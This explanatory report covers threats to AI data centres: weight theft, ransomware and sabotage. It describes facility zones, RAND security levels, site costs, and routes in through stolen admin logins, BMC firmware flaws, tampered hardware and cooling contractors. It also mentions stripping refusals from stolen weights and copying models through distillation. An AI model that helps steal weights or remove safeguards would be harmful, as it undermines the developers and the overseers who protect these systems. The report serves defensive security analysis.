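# Espionage, ransomware and sabotage against AI data centres, and the gaps in the rules that protect them

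## What an AI data centre is and who secures which part

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers and the storage, networks, power supply and cooling they need. An artificial intelligence (AI) data centre is one that a company builds, or largely uses, to train and run AI models. Most of its computing happens on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once. During training, which can take weeks or months, a model learns from data. Inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests.

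Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which hold what the model has learned. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, a thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Spies may therefore want to copy the file. Criminals may lock a facility's machines and demand money, and a hostile state may want the facility to stop working. What these attackers can achieve depends on which part of the facility they reach, and the resistance they meet depends on the company that secures that part.

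### Four zones and one training run

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: access, data storage, computing and management. A single training run involves all four zones. NIST had earlier developed the same division for supercomputers.

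Work in an AI data centre starts in the access zone, which connects the facility to the outside world. Engineers log in here, and software there checks who they are and what they may do. Dedicated machines called data transfer nodes bring in the training data from external storage. If the facility also serves users, this zone usually contains an AI gateway, which receives their requests, filters them and passes them to the right servers. Some high-security sites limit the rate at which data can enter or leave.

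Incoming data goes to the data storage zone. Raw text, video and audio usually sit in object storage, a relatively cheap system that can grow very large because it supports only two operations, putting an item in and getting it out. Software then converts the raw data into tokens, the small units that a language model processes, and faster file systems supply them to the accelerators. The storage zone also holds the weights.

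In the computing zone, each server, or node, carries several accelerators with fast memory packaged alongside them. One kind of network joins the accelerators within a rack and another joins the racks. During training, each accelerator uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors. The accelerators exchange these results, update the weights and repeat the process. Because the accelerators depend on each other at every step, one failed node can halt a run that has been going for weeks. Guo and Tomlinson describe sites where hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly.

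For this reason the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart. If it saves one every hour, a failure wipes out at most about an hour of work on every accelerator in the job. An attacker who stopped the run and also destroyed the checkpoints could wipe out all the work done so far. A checkpoint contains the model's weights at that point in training, so one saved late in the run is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

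Administrators oversee all this from the management zone, where they schedule jobs, assign accounts, read logs and watch for intruders. The management plane is the networks and software they use to configure, update and restart the machines. It includes the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on each server's main circuit board. The BMC works independently of the server's operating system, even when the server is off, and a separate network links it to the management zone. If a node freezes, an administrator can restart it through the BMC without walking to the rack. The BMC can also install firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and change how the server boots. An intruder who gains control of the BMC can do the same things, and security software running on the server may not detect it.

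### Power, cooling, buildings, suppliers and staff

The four zones cover only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the personnel to a related NIST effort. A training run needs all of these. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as power, cooling and doors. If the cooling fails, the accelerators have to slow down or stop even if their software is secure, so an attacker can interrupt a run without entering any of the four zones.

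Suppliers provide the chips, servers, firmware and much of the software, and they often keep updating them after delivery. RAND's advice on defending against organised criminals extends supply-chain security to the air conditioners. The staff include administrators, engineers, guards, electricians and contractors. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because these programs act with some autonomy inside the facility.

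### How it differs from an ordinary cloud facility

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, finds that AI data centres and ordinary cloud facilities have the same five components, which are computing, storage, networks, power and cooling. Lee finds the main difference for security in the chips. An ordinary cloud facility relies mostly on central processing units, which are general-purpose processors that suit many kinds of software. It typically runs many unrelated jobs for many customers, and if one server fails, the operator can move its jobs to another. A large AI training run may tie tens of thousands of accelerators into one job. Accelerators draw more power and give off more heat than central processing units, and a fault in one place spreads to the whole job.

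The power AI data centres need also affects where companies build them. Lee reports that in April 2024 about half of the more than 2,500 data centres in the United States were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, close to users so that requests take less time to travel. Companies are putting new training sites in more remote places, such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, to be near power plants and to avoid straining big-city grids. Inference sites can stay close to the cities.

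The line between AI data centres and ordinary cloud data centres is not always sharp. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI data centres that use standard cloud software and split single accelerators among several customers. They also describe how Microsoft links some of its data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together. When a training run spans several sites in this way, the cables are part of the facility.

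### Operator, tenant and model owner

Up to three parties are responsible for security. The operator runs the facility, the tenant is the company whose workloads run in it, and the model owner holds the rights to the weights. An AI developer that trains its own models in its own buildings is all three. It alone decides how to guard the doors, who may use the management plane and where to store model checkpoints, and it is clearly responsible for anything left unprotected. It still depends on its suppliers and the electricity company.

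In a shared facility, security work divides roughly at the server. The operator secures the building, the OT, the hardware, the BMCs and the management plane. The tenant secures its own accounts, software and data, and decides which of its employees may see them. The model owner may be the tenant or a third company. Suppose a hospital rents accelerators from a cloud company and runs a developer's model on them. The hospital wants to keep its patients' records from the other two, the developer wants to keep its weights from the other two, and the cloud company has to protect its machines against its customers' software. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma". These interests conflict because an operator that can inspect everything on its machines is better able to find malicious code, but also better able to copy the weights.

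Confidential computing eases the conflict. The hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while it is in use, so that not even the operator can read it. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the threat models of commercial products leave out physical attacks. This is a serious exception in a shared building, where the operator's staff have physical access to the machines.

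Who secures what also depends on the contract. Some operators rent out "bare metal", whole servers over which the tenant has full control. A tenant can tamper with firmware that stays on the server for the next customer, and only the operator can check it between tenants. Not every copy of the weights stays in the data centre. RAND counted five environments in which a model needs protection, from the training run to the premises of a customer that runs the model itself. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said AI developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

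### A copy, a payment or a loss

The same break-in can serve different ends, so espionage, ransomware and sabotage are best defined by what the attacker wants. Spies want to copy model weights, algorithms, training data or customers' data. The original stays in place, and the victim may never notice. Ransomware attackers want a payment, and use malicious software to lock systems or data. Saboteurs want to damage equipment, service or a model, through software or physical force.

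The technique alone does not determine whether an attack is espionage, ransomware or sabotage. RAND lists WannaCry and NotPetya together because both relied on flaws in very widely used software. WannaCry was ransomware and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya was a wiper, a program that destroys data, and cost its victims more than $10 billion in total. Copying data does not always amount to espionage either. Lee recounts that in 2024 attackers hit Bender, a German supplier of power equipment to data centres, with ransomware and also gained access to its account, financial and banking data. If they used that access to press for payment, the case is still one of ransomware.

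Some intrusions fit none of the definitions. For example, an operator might find an unknown account that has been in its management plane for eight months, with no files taken, no machines locked and nothing broken. The account's owner may have been looking for the model weights, preparing an extortion, or pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access now to disrupt the facility later, for example in a war. Until the owner acts, the traces may be identical, so the operator has to prepare for all three outcomes. The intrusion is best described as unauthorised access of unknown purpose. Crime statistics can include such cases, since the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) has an entry for unlawful access, including failed attempts, alongside its entry for attacks that overload a service. A legal duty to report only stolen data or interrupted service would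 not cover them.

### Classes of attacker and the five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. For each class, it defined a security level (SL), the protection a system would need to withstand those attackers.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Who is behind them | One measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with more than one proof of identity |
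| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A software interface that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave |
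| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The classes describe operations more than organisations, so a strong group carrying out a minor operation counts as a weaker attacker. The classes also overlap. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, cites Google research on criminal marketplaces where state hackers as well as criminals can obtain stolen data, malware and ready-made access to victims' networks.

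To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which class of attacker could carry out each one, and assigned protective measures accordingly. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

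The original scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, so an SL2 rating does not mean a facility can stop a dishonest employee. RAND also considered only the theft of weights, not attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable. Some of its measures, such as backups, also help against those attacks, but a high rating does not show that a facility can resist ransomware or sabotage.

The scale's terms have nonetheless come into common use. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each capability threshold at which it considers a model dangerous. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) continues this approach. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework's new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*,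 Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach the top level.

Thiergart and colleagues have gone furthest in turning SL5 into requirements. Their March 2026 draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and data centre companies and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft is an overlay, which means it selects and adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Unlike RAND in 2024, the group aims to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, so its scope includes sabotage.

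"SL3" on its own is now ambiguous, because it could refer to either of two scales. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to the methods behind a model, which are held in code, documents and employees' heads. They call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and the new ones ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. They say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

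## Why concentrated value makes these facilities targets

The case for treating AI data centres as targets rests on four premises:

1. An AI data centre holds a great deal of value.
2. That value sits in few places.
3. An attacker can take it, hold it hostage or destroy it.
4. Attacking a facility costs far less than building one.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion that attackers have good reason to choose these facilities. In them, value means what the owner has paid or could lose, but an owner can lose billions without the attacker gaining anything. Each premise therefore needs testing against what a particular attacker would gain, as well as against the figures.

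### How much money is in the buildings

Four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' own forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, including $220 billion for Amazon. Most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. Some of the companies' capital spending pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

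A single AI data centre can now cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size and cost of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026 and should reach $72.9 billion in early 2028. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the cost of a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, at $35.8 billion. That site has since grown by nearly a third, which would bring its cost to about $47 billion at the same cost per megawatt.

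The models are harder to price. Developers seldom publish what it costs to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but rental prices allow a rough calculation. A training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for 90 days would use 216 million accelerator-hours. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for each H100 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the run would cost about $590 million. Nvidia's newer and faster B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Ninety days on 100,000 B200s would cost about $2.1 billion and allow a much larger run. Both runs are hypothetical, and the estimates exclude salaries, data and the experiments that come before a big run.

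Spending does not prove value, and investors have begun to doubt that these buildings will pay for themselves. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. But customers are competing for the computing time. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that even the six-year-old A100 chip cost more to rent than it had in January.

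### How few places hold it

The five largest sites in Epoch AI's latest ranking are all in the United States. IT power here means the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s that would do the same work.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | Computing capacity in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
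| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the chance that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value at about 80%, so New Carlisle could actually be larger than Colossus 2.

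Together the five sites have 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Their share of the world total is smaller, because Epoch AI looks mainly for large, recent sites and misses many small ones. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 large American sites at about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide. An attacker could not stop AI by hitting a handful of buildings. But the amount at stake at each site is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

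The concentration is more serious for an individual developer. In Epoch AI's records, Anthropic uses chips that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and a smaller company, Fluidstack, while OpenAI's working sites belong to Microsoft and Oracle. If an owner manages several sites with the same software, one intrusion into that software could affect a developer at all of them. A power failure at a single site, Colossus 2, would also affect three companies at once.

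Some developers can fall back on other sites. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, as spread over three states. If New Carlisle went down, Anthropic would still have the other sites. Having several sites protects equipment better than it protects a training run that spans them, since losing one site can halt the whole run. The claim that the value sits in few places is therefore roughly right for one company or one training run, but wrong for AI computing as a whole.

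### What a lost day of computing costs

An operator cannot sell computing hours lost in an outage at a later date. The simplest way to estimate the daily loss is to multiply the number of accelerators by the hourly rent and by 24. At $2 an hour, which is now too low, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose $4.8 million a day.

| Accelerator and price | Rent per hour | Loss per day for 100,000 |
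|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $4.8 million |
| H100, price paid, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $6.6 million |
| H100, price advertised, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $8.5 million |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $22.8 million |
| B300, late November 2026 | $10.85 | $26.0 million |

The last two rows best match the newest sites, since Epoch AI thinks Colossus 2 runs on B200s and B300s, but they are also less certain. EconoTimes calls these prices "implied", and S&P Global Energy, which has only just begun publishing daily benchmarks, warns that rental prices vary with the chip, provider and contract.

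The estimate also assumes that every accelerator was busy. Epoch AI puts average power use at 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If 70% of the B200s were working when the outage began, the daily loss would fall to about $16 million. But rent excludes the cost of a delayed product or of a hospital being unable to use its model. Customers bear part of that loss, which weakens the owner's incentive to pay for security.

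A sudden stop also loses the training progress made since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, that is at most about $950,000 of work on 100,000 B200s. If an attacker also destroyed every checkpoint thirty days into the run, the loss would be about $685 million.

### What a thief, an extortionist and a hostile state each want

Most of the $39.3 billion at New Carlisle is in physical assets that a remote thief cannot steal, but model weights are a file that can be sent over a network. Stolen weights are worth roughly what the thief saves on training and research, minus the cost of the machines needed to run them. In the examples above, training alone cost between $590 million and $2.1 billion, but a thief saves that much only if they would otherwise have paid for such a run. A criminal without accelerators would have to find a buyer. Code, research methods and customers' data may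 be easier to use or sell than weights.

An extortionist can profit from an attack without being able to use anything in the facility, because the ransom depends on how badly the victim wants it back. A victim acting purely on cost would pay no more than it expects to lose by refusing. For an operator that can restore 100,000 B200s within two days, that is about $46 million, plus whatever harm the criminals could do with copied data. If the only checkpoints are gone, it is hundreds of millions. Debt may add to the pressure, because interest is due whether or not the machines are running. PYMNTS Intelligence found that of five large technology companies, only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's spending on property and equipment from operating cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money, though that does not mean they are in difficulty.

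A hostile state may also want to steal a model's weights, but unlike a thief or a ransomware gang, it can gain from destruction alone. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rival countries that each try to build up their own AI and hold back the other's. In the model, a country can degrade its rival's supply of accelerators, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. A data centre brings several of these together in one place. The model is so far a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, and it assumes that AI computing is a form of national power. It explains why a state might attack a data centre, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

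States do act on such motives. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls data centres "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable", and cites the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. A state whose own sites are small also has less to fear from retaliation of the same kind. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

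### Is attacking really so cheap?

Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the national security risks of AI, published the report in April 2025. In November 2024, Harris and Harris had toured a working site with former special-forces and intelligence personnel. One special-forces specialist judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, provided the attacker had the necessary parts. When they asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he or she replied, "A year? Six months at least."

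Outsiders can check very little of this. Harris and Harris blacked out the method and the component, and did not name the site, because their sources feared that someone would copy the attack. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves readers with one specialist's cost estimate and one security lead's repair estimate. Nobody tried the attack, and the $20,000 may not cover scouting the site, training a team or getting away. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an entry on the report in its log of AI incidents, *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025). The entry adds no confirmation, since it consists of machine-written summaries of press articles about Gladstone's own findings.

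The long repair time is the more believable part of the claim. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back-order for several years, so a cheap attack on a part that can't be replaced quickly does expensive damage. They also say that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If they are right, owners could close the gap these figures describe, and the figures may no longer hold for sites built since 2024.

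The ratio also doesn't carry over to the largest campuses. New Carlisle's $39.3 billion is spread across 18 working buildings, or about $2.2 billion each. A strike like the one Gladstone describes might disable only one of them, unless it hit something they share, such as a substation. Colossus 2 looks more exposed, because in August 2026 Epoch AI attributed its 946 MW to two buildings, with a third under construction.

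The SL5 Task Force assumes that the strongest attackers have a budget of up to $1 billion. That is about a fortieth of the cost of New Carlisle, but a thief's alternative is to train a model, not to build a data centre, and training cost between $590 million and $2.1 billion in the examples above. Stealing a model from a very well-defended site could therefore cost as much as training one, while stealing from a weakly defended site costs far less. This difference is the best argument for raising the level of protection even where perfect security is out of reach.

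Harris and Harris accept that no facility can be impenetrable, and want defences good enough that the victim can at least identify the attacker and threaten to retaliate. If that threat is credible, a state considering a $20,000 strike has to weigh the retaliation as well as the expense. Attacking is probably much cheaper than building when the aim is to interrupt a site, but the case for this is much weaker for theft and for any attacker who expects retaliation.

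### Cheaper routes to the same thing

Model weights lose value quickly. A developer that can use a site twice as large every seven months can keep training stronger models, and customers move on to them. A thief who needs half a year to copy the weights and set up the machines to run them may end up with an outdated model. That makes any single theft less valuable, but it also gives a spy a reason to stay, since hidden access that yields each new model is worth more than one copy. A model that can help with a cyberattack can also still do so after a better one appears. Rents for old chips show that accelerators have held their value well, so the rapid ageing of weights hardly affects the incentive for extortion or sabotage.

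If the best open models, whose weights anyone may download, trail the leading closed models by only a few months, then stealing a closed model gains only a few months' advantage. For most companies, that would not be worth the risk of prison. A government that believes it is in a race may decide otherwise, particularly if the developer has not released the model or considers it too dangerous to release. Open models also don't reduce a criminal's incentive to steal customers' records or extort the operator.

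A rival can copy much of a model's behaviour without breaking in, using a method called distillation. It sends the model a large number of questions through its public interface, saves the answers, and trains its own model to respond the same way. If each answer cost ten cents, ten million would cost $1 million, though the rival would still need its own model and the computing power to train it. For a company that only wants a competitive product, distillation is probably a better option than theft.

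Distillation has limits. The copy learns only from the answers it has seen, and may do badly on tasks that the questions did not cover. The developer can also notice the traffic and close the accounts, and distillation does not work on a model that has no public interface. Someone who has the weights can run the original in private, study how it works and train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Data centres therefore attract mainly thieves who want unreleased models or full control, and these are more likely to be states than ordinary competitors.

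People may be easier to reach than servers. The public cases that Harris and Harris list as evidence of Chinese spying are consistent with this. Hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened data on its cloud servers. None of these attackers had to break into a data centre physically. Harris and Harris also say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers, and report that insiders told them states regularly stole model weights. Those insiders are anonymous, and the listed cases do not establish theft on that scale.

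For espionage, the office may well be a better target than the data centre, especially where researchers keep model weights on their own machines. An extortionist can start there too. But someone who breaks into an office can't switch off 100,000 accelerators unless they obtain the login of someone who administers them.

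## How attackers get in: suppliers, firmware, remote maintenance and staff

An intruder with an administrator's login can copy checkpoints, lock the servers or shut them down, so such a login is useful to spies, extortionists and saboteurs alike. Attackers can also get in through flawed firmware, tampered hardware, a contractor's remote connection or a dishonest employee, though each gives access to a different part of the facility.

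### Stolen administrator logins

A stolen login is hard to spot because the systems treat whoever uses it as the administrator. Detection is even harder in AI data centres, where hardware fails so often that administrators and their automatic tools must be able to restart any server at any time. A restart in the middle of the night is routine, so an intruder who causes one may attract little attention.

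*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, lists phishing-resistant login among its first defences. One example is a physical key that responds only to the genuine login page, so a password stolen through a deceptive email is useless on its own. The key does not help if the attacker already controls an administrator's laptop and waits for its owner to log in. Operators can limit the damage by dividing permissions between accounts, so that the one that restarts servers cannot read model weights, and by requiring a second person's approval to delete checkpoints. These controls slow repairs during a breakdown, when delay is most harmful to a company with 100,000 idle accelerators.

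### Volt Typhoon and access kept in reserve

The advisory describes Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. American agencies found it in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, where in some cases it had had access for at least five years. It usually got in through flaws in internet-facing network equipment, obtained administrators' credentials, and then used tools already on the victim's systems, which left security software little to detect.

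Once inside, the group mostly studied the network and came back for fresh passwords. In one case it probably copied the victim's account database from three servers over four years. The agencies concluded with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. The group also tested logins for operational technology (OT) and in one confirmed case reached a control system. This is better evidence of that aim than its low activity, since a patient spy would also stay quiet. CISA and its partners say such access could let the group manipulate server-room cooling, among other things, but they do not report that it did.

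Volt Typhoon has since gone after systems that resemble the management plane of an AI data centre. In October 2026, researchers at the telecoms company Lumen described how the group had exploited flaws, at least four of them previously unknown, in software that manages whole networks or fleets of computers. One such system controls many machines, so the group no longer had to risk detection by moving from one to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). In several cases the intruders erased or altered logs. They also hid their origin by routing each session through a chain of up to six hacked routers and pieces of office equipment, the last of them in the United States.

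The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that Lumen's researchers advise owners to restrict access to administrative interfaces from the internet, patch quickly and keep logs for longer. An operator that deletes its logs after a year will struggle to find out how an intruder got in five years ago. The logs also need to be on a separate system that the accounts they record can't reach.

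### Were data centre operators among the victims?

The victims that Help Net Security lists from Lumen's research include IT firms and managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems and may have access to data centres. The list includes no data centre operators, but Lumen's lead researcher warned that the findings were not a complete census of the group's activity. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the victims also include Energy Department facilities and utilities. A hacker who can disrupt a utility might cut the power to a data centre without entering its network.

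The press has named Digital Realty, a large data centre operator, as a possible victim of another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon. That group is known mainly for breaking into telecoms companies to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. Government investigators also saw these attackers target systems that deliver services directly to customers, according to a joint advisory from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

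The evidence that Digital Realty was breached is thin. *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (Defense One, 2025) cites one anonymous person, who said CISA believed the company "may have been compromised". CISA would not comment, and Digital Realty did not reply. A breach could be serious, because the company has more than 300 data centres and lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients. Eric Hanselman, an analyst quoted in the article, said an intruder there might monitor traffic that may be less well protected because it never crosses the open internet.

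The evidence is better for smaller companies. Dutch intelligence services found that Salt Typhoon had targeted small internet and hosting providers in the Netherlands, according to The Record. Hosting providers rent out servers, so they are the closest to officially confirmed data centre victims. The hackers reached the providers' routers, but the intelligence services found no evidence that they got further into the internal networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Netherlands Confirms China's Salt Typhoon Targeted Small Dutch Telcos*.

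Salt Typhoon also reached a T-Mobile system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how the telecoms company's security chief and three colleagues went there in 2024 and cut the machine's cable. T-Mobile was the known victim, and the article does not suggest that the hackers took over the building's own systems. Disconnecting a server would be more disruptive in an AI data centre, where it can halt a whole training run.

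None of these reports places either group inside an AI data centre, but that is only weak reassurance because some companies prefer not to look for intruders. One of Defense One's sources said that outside lawyers told incident-response staff at two large American telecoms companies not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon.

A hostile state may also have equipment openly in the same building. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies still had equipment and network connections in the United States after the regulator had denied or revoked their licences. ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup* reports that they also kept space in data centres, and that Chinese state media dismissed the findings as politicised and lacking technical evidence. The committee found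 unusual internet routing at the time of known hacks, but this does not prove that the companies took part, and the committee claims only that their remaining operations may help future attacks.

### Firmware and the BMC

A flaw in the BMC can let an attacker bypass the login check. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, the BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to server makers. AMI gave it a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

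Anyone who exploits the flaw gains full control of the server. Eclypsium warns in *A Historic First* that attackers could install ransomware beneath the operating system or damage the hardware with excess voltage. They might also spread from one BMC to thousands of servers and make them keep restarting until staff intervene in person. None of these effects has been recorded, and Eclypsium sells protection against them.

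CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence that attackers were using it, but did not name the attackers or victims. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists 16 July as the deadline for a fix, eighteen weeks after the disclosure. The deadline bound only federal agencies.

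The flaw affects only MegaRAC releases before 12.7 and 13.5, so a fix exists. But the fix has to pass from AMI through the server makers to the operators, who first need to know which of their machines contain the software. The brand is a poor guide, because NVD also lists products from the storage company NetApp as affected. Operators may then have to take servers out of a training run to update them.

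The best protection in the meantime is to keep the BMCs on a separate network that neither the internet nor tenants can reach. Dividing that network into segments also makes it harder for an intruder to get from one BMC to the rest. On bare-metal servers, operators have to check the BMC firmware between tenants, because changes made by one tenant can remain for the next, as Eclypsium demonstrated on cloud servers in 2019.

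### Tampered hardware and Chinese-made parts

A hostile state could also plant a weakness in equipment before it reaches the data centre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, counts hardware supply-chain attacks among the neglected threats to AI data centres. The attacker might tamper with cables, cooling or power systems as well as computing hardware. A hidden function in a network device might copy data, and one in a power unit might switch the unit off.

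Buyers can do little to rule this out by inspection. A large site contains a vast number of parts, and a clean sample is little evidence that the rest of the delivery is safe. An update can also add a hidden function after a device has passed every test. An operator that distrusts one supplier may not find another in time because of the long back-orders that Harris and Harris describe.

IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky because the Chinese state has more power over factories on its own territory than over those abroad, and could withhold supplies. AI data centres depend on some of these parts, so IAPS wants governments to identify which key components come from China and then move production to places they trust more.

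Moving production would reduce the risk of deliberate tampering by China but would not prevent flaws like the one in MegaRAC, which came from an American company. IAPS accepts that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. The country of assembly also reveals little about who wrote the firmware or who can change it. In *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises developers to trace where power, cooling, control, security and network equipment is designed, made, programmed, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns each supplier. This tracing goes further than checking a purchase against US restrictions on foreign equipment. It also has to happen early, because replacing a part is much harder once a building depends on it.

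Tracing will not catch every bad part, so operators also need to limit what one could do. A cooling unit with a hidden remote-control function is much less useful to an attacker if it cannot connect to anything outside the building.

### Contractors for cooling and power

Some suppliers keep a connection to the equipment they install so that their technicians can check temperatures and repair faults remotely. Anyone who breaks into the supplier may be able to use the same connection. Tenable, which sells security products for data centres, warns in its blog post *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era* that a breach of a supplier's maintenance portal could give attackers control of the cooling and trigger a safety shutdown. A shutdown would be enough for an extortionist or saboteur, but a spy would gain less unless the cooling network also connects to the zones that hold data.

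According to Tenable, many cooling and power systems use decades-old protocols that lack encryption and don't check who is giving a command. Operators are reluctant to update these systems because many promise 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and a faulty update could use that up at once. Tenable concedes that the risk from an update can be greater than the risk of an attack. Operators also have good reason to want contractors to be able to connect remotely as soon as the cooling fails.

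Attackers have already reached cooling equipment on a large scale. WilmerHale cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away stock. WilmerHale does not say whether the attackers got in through a contractor.

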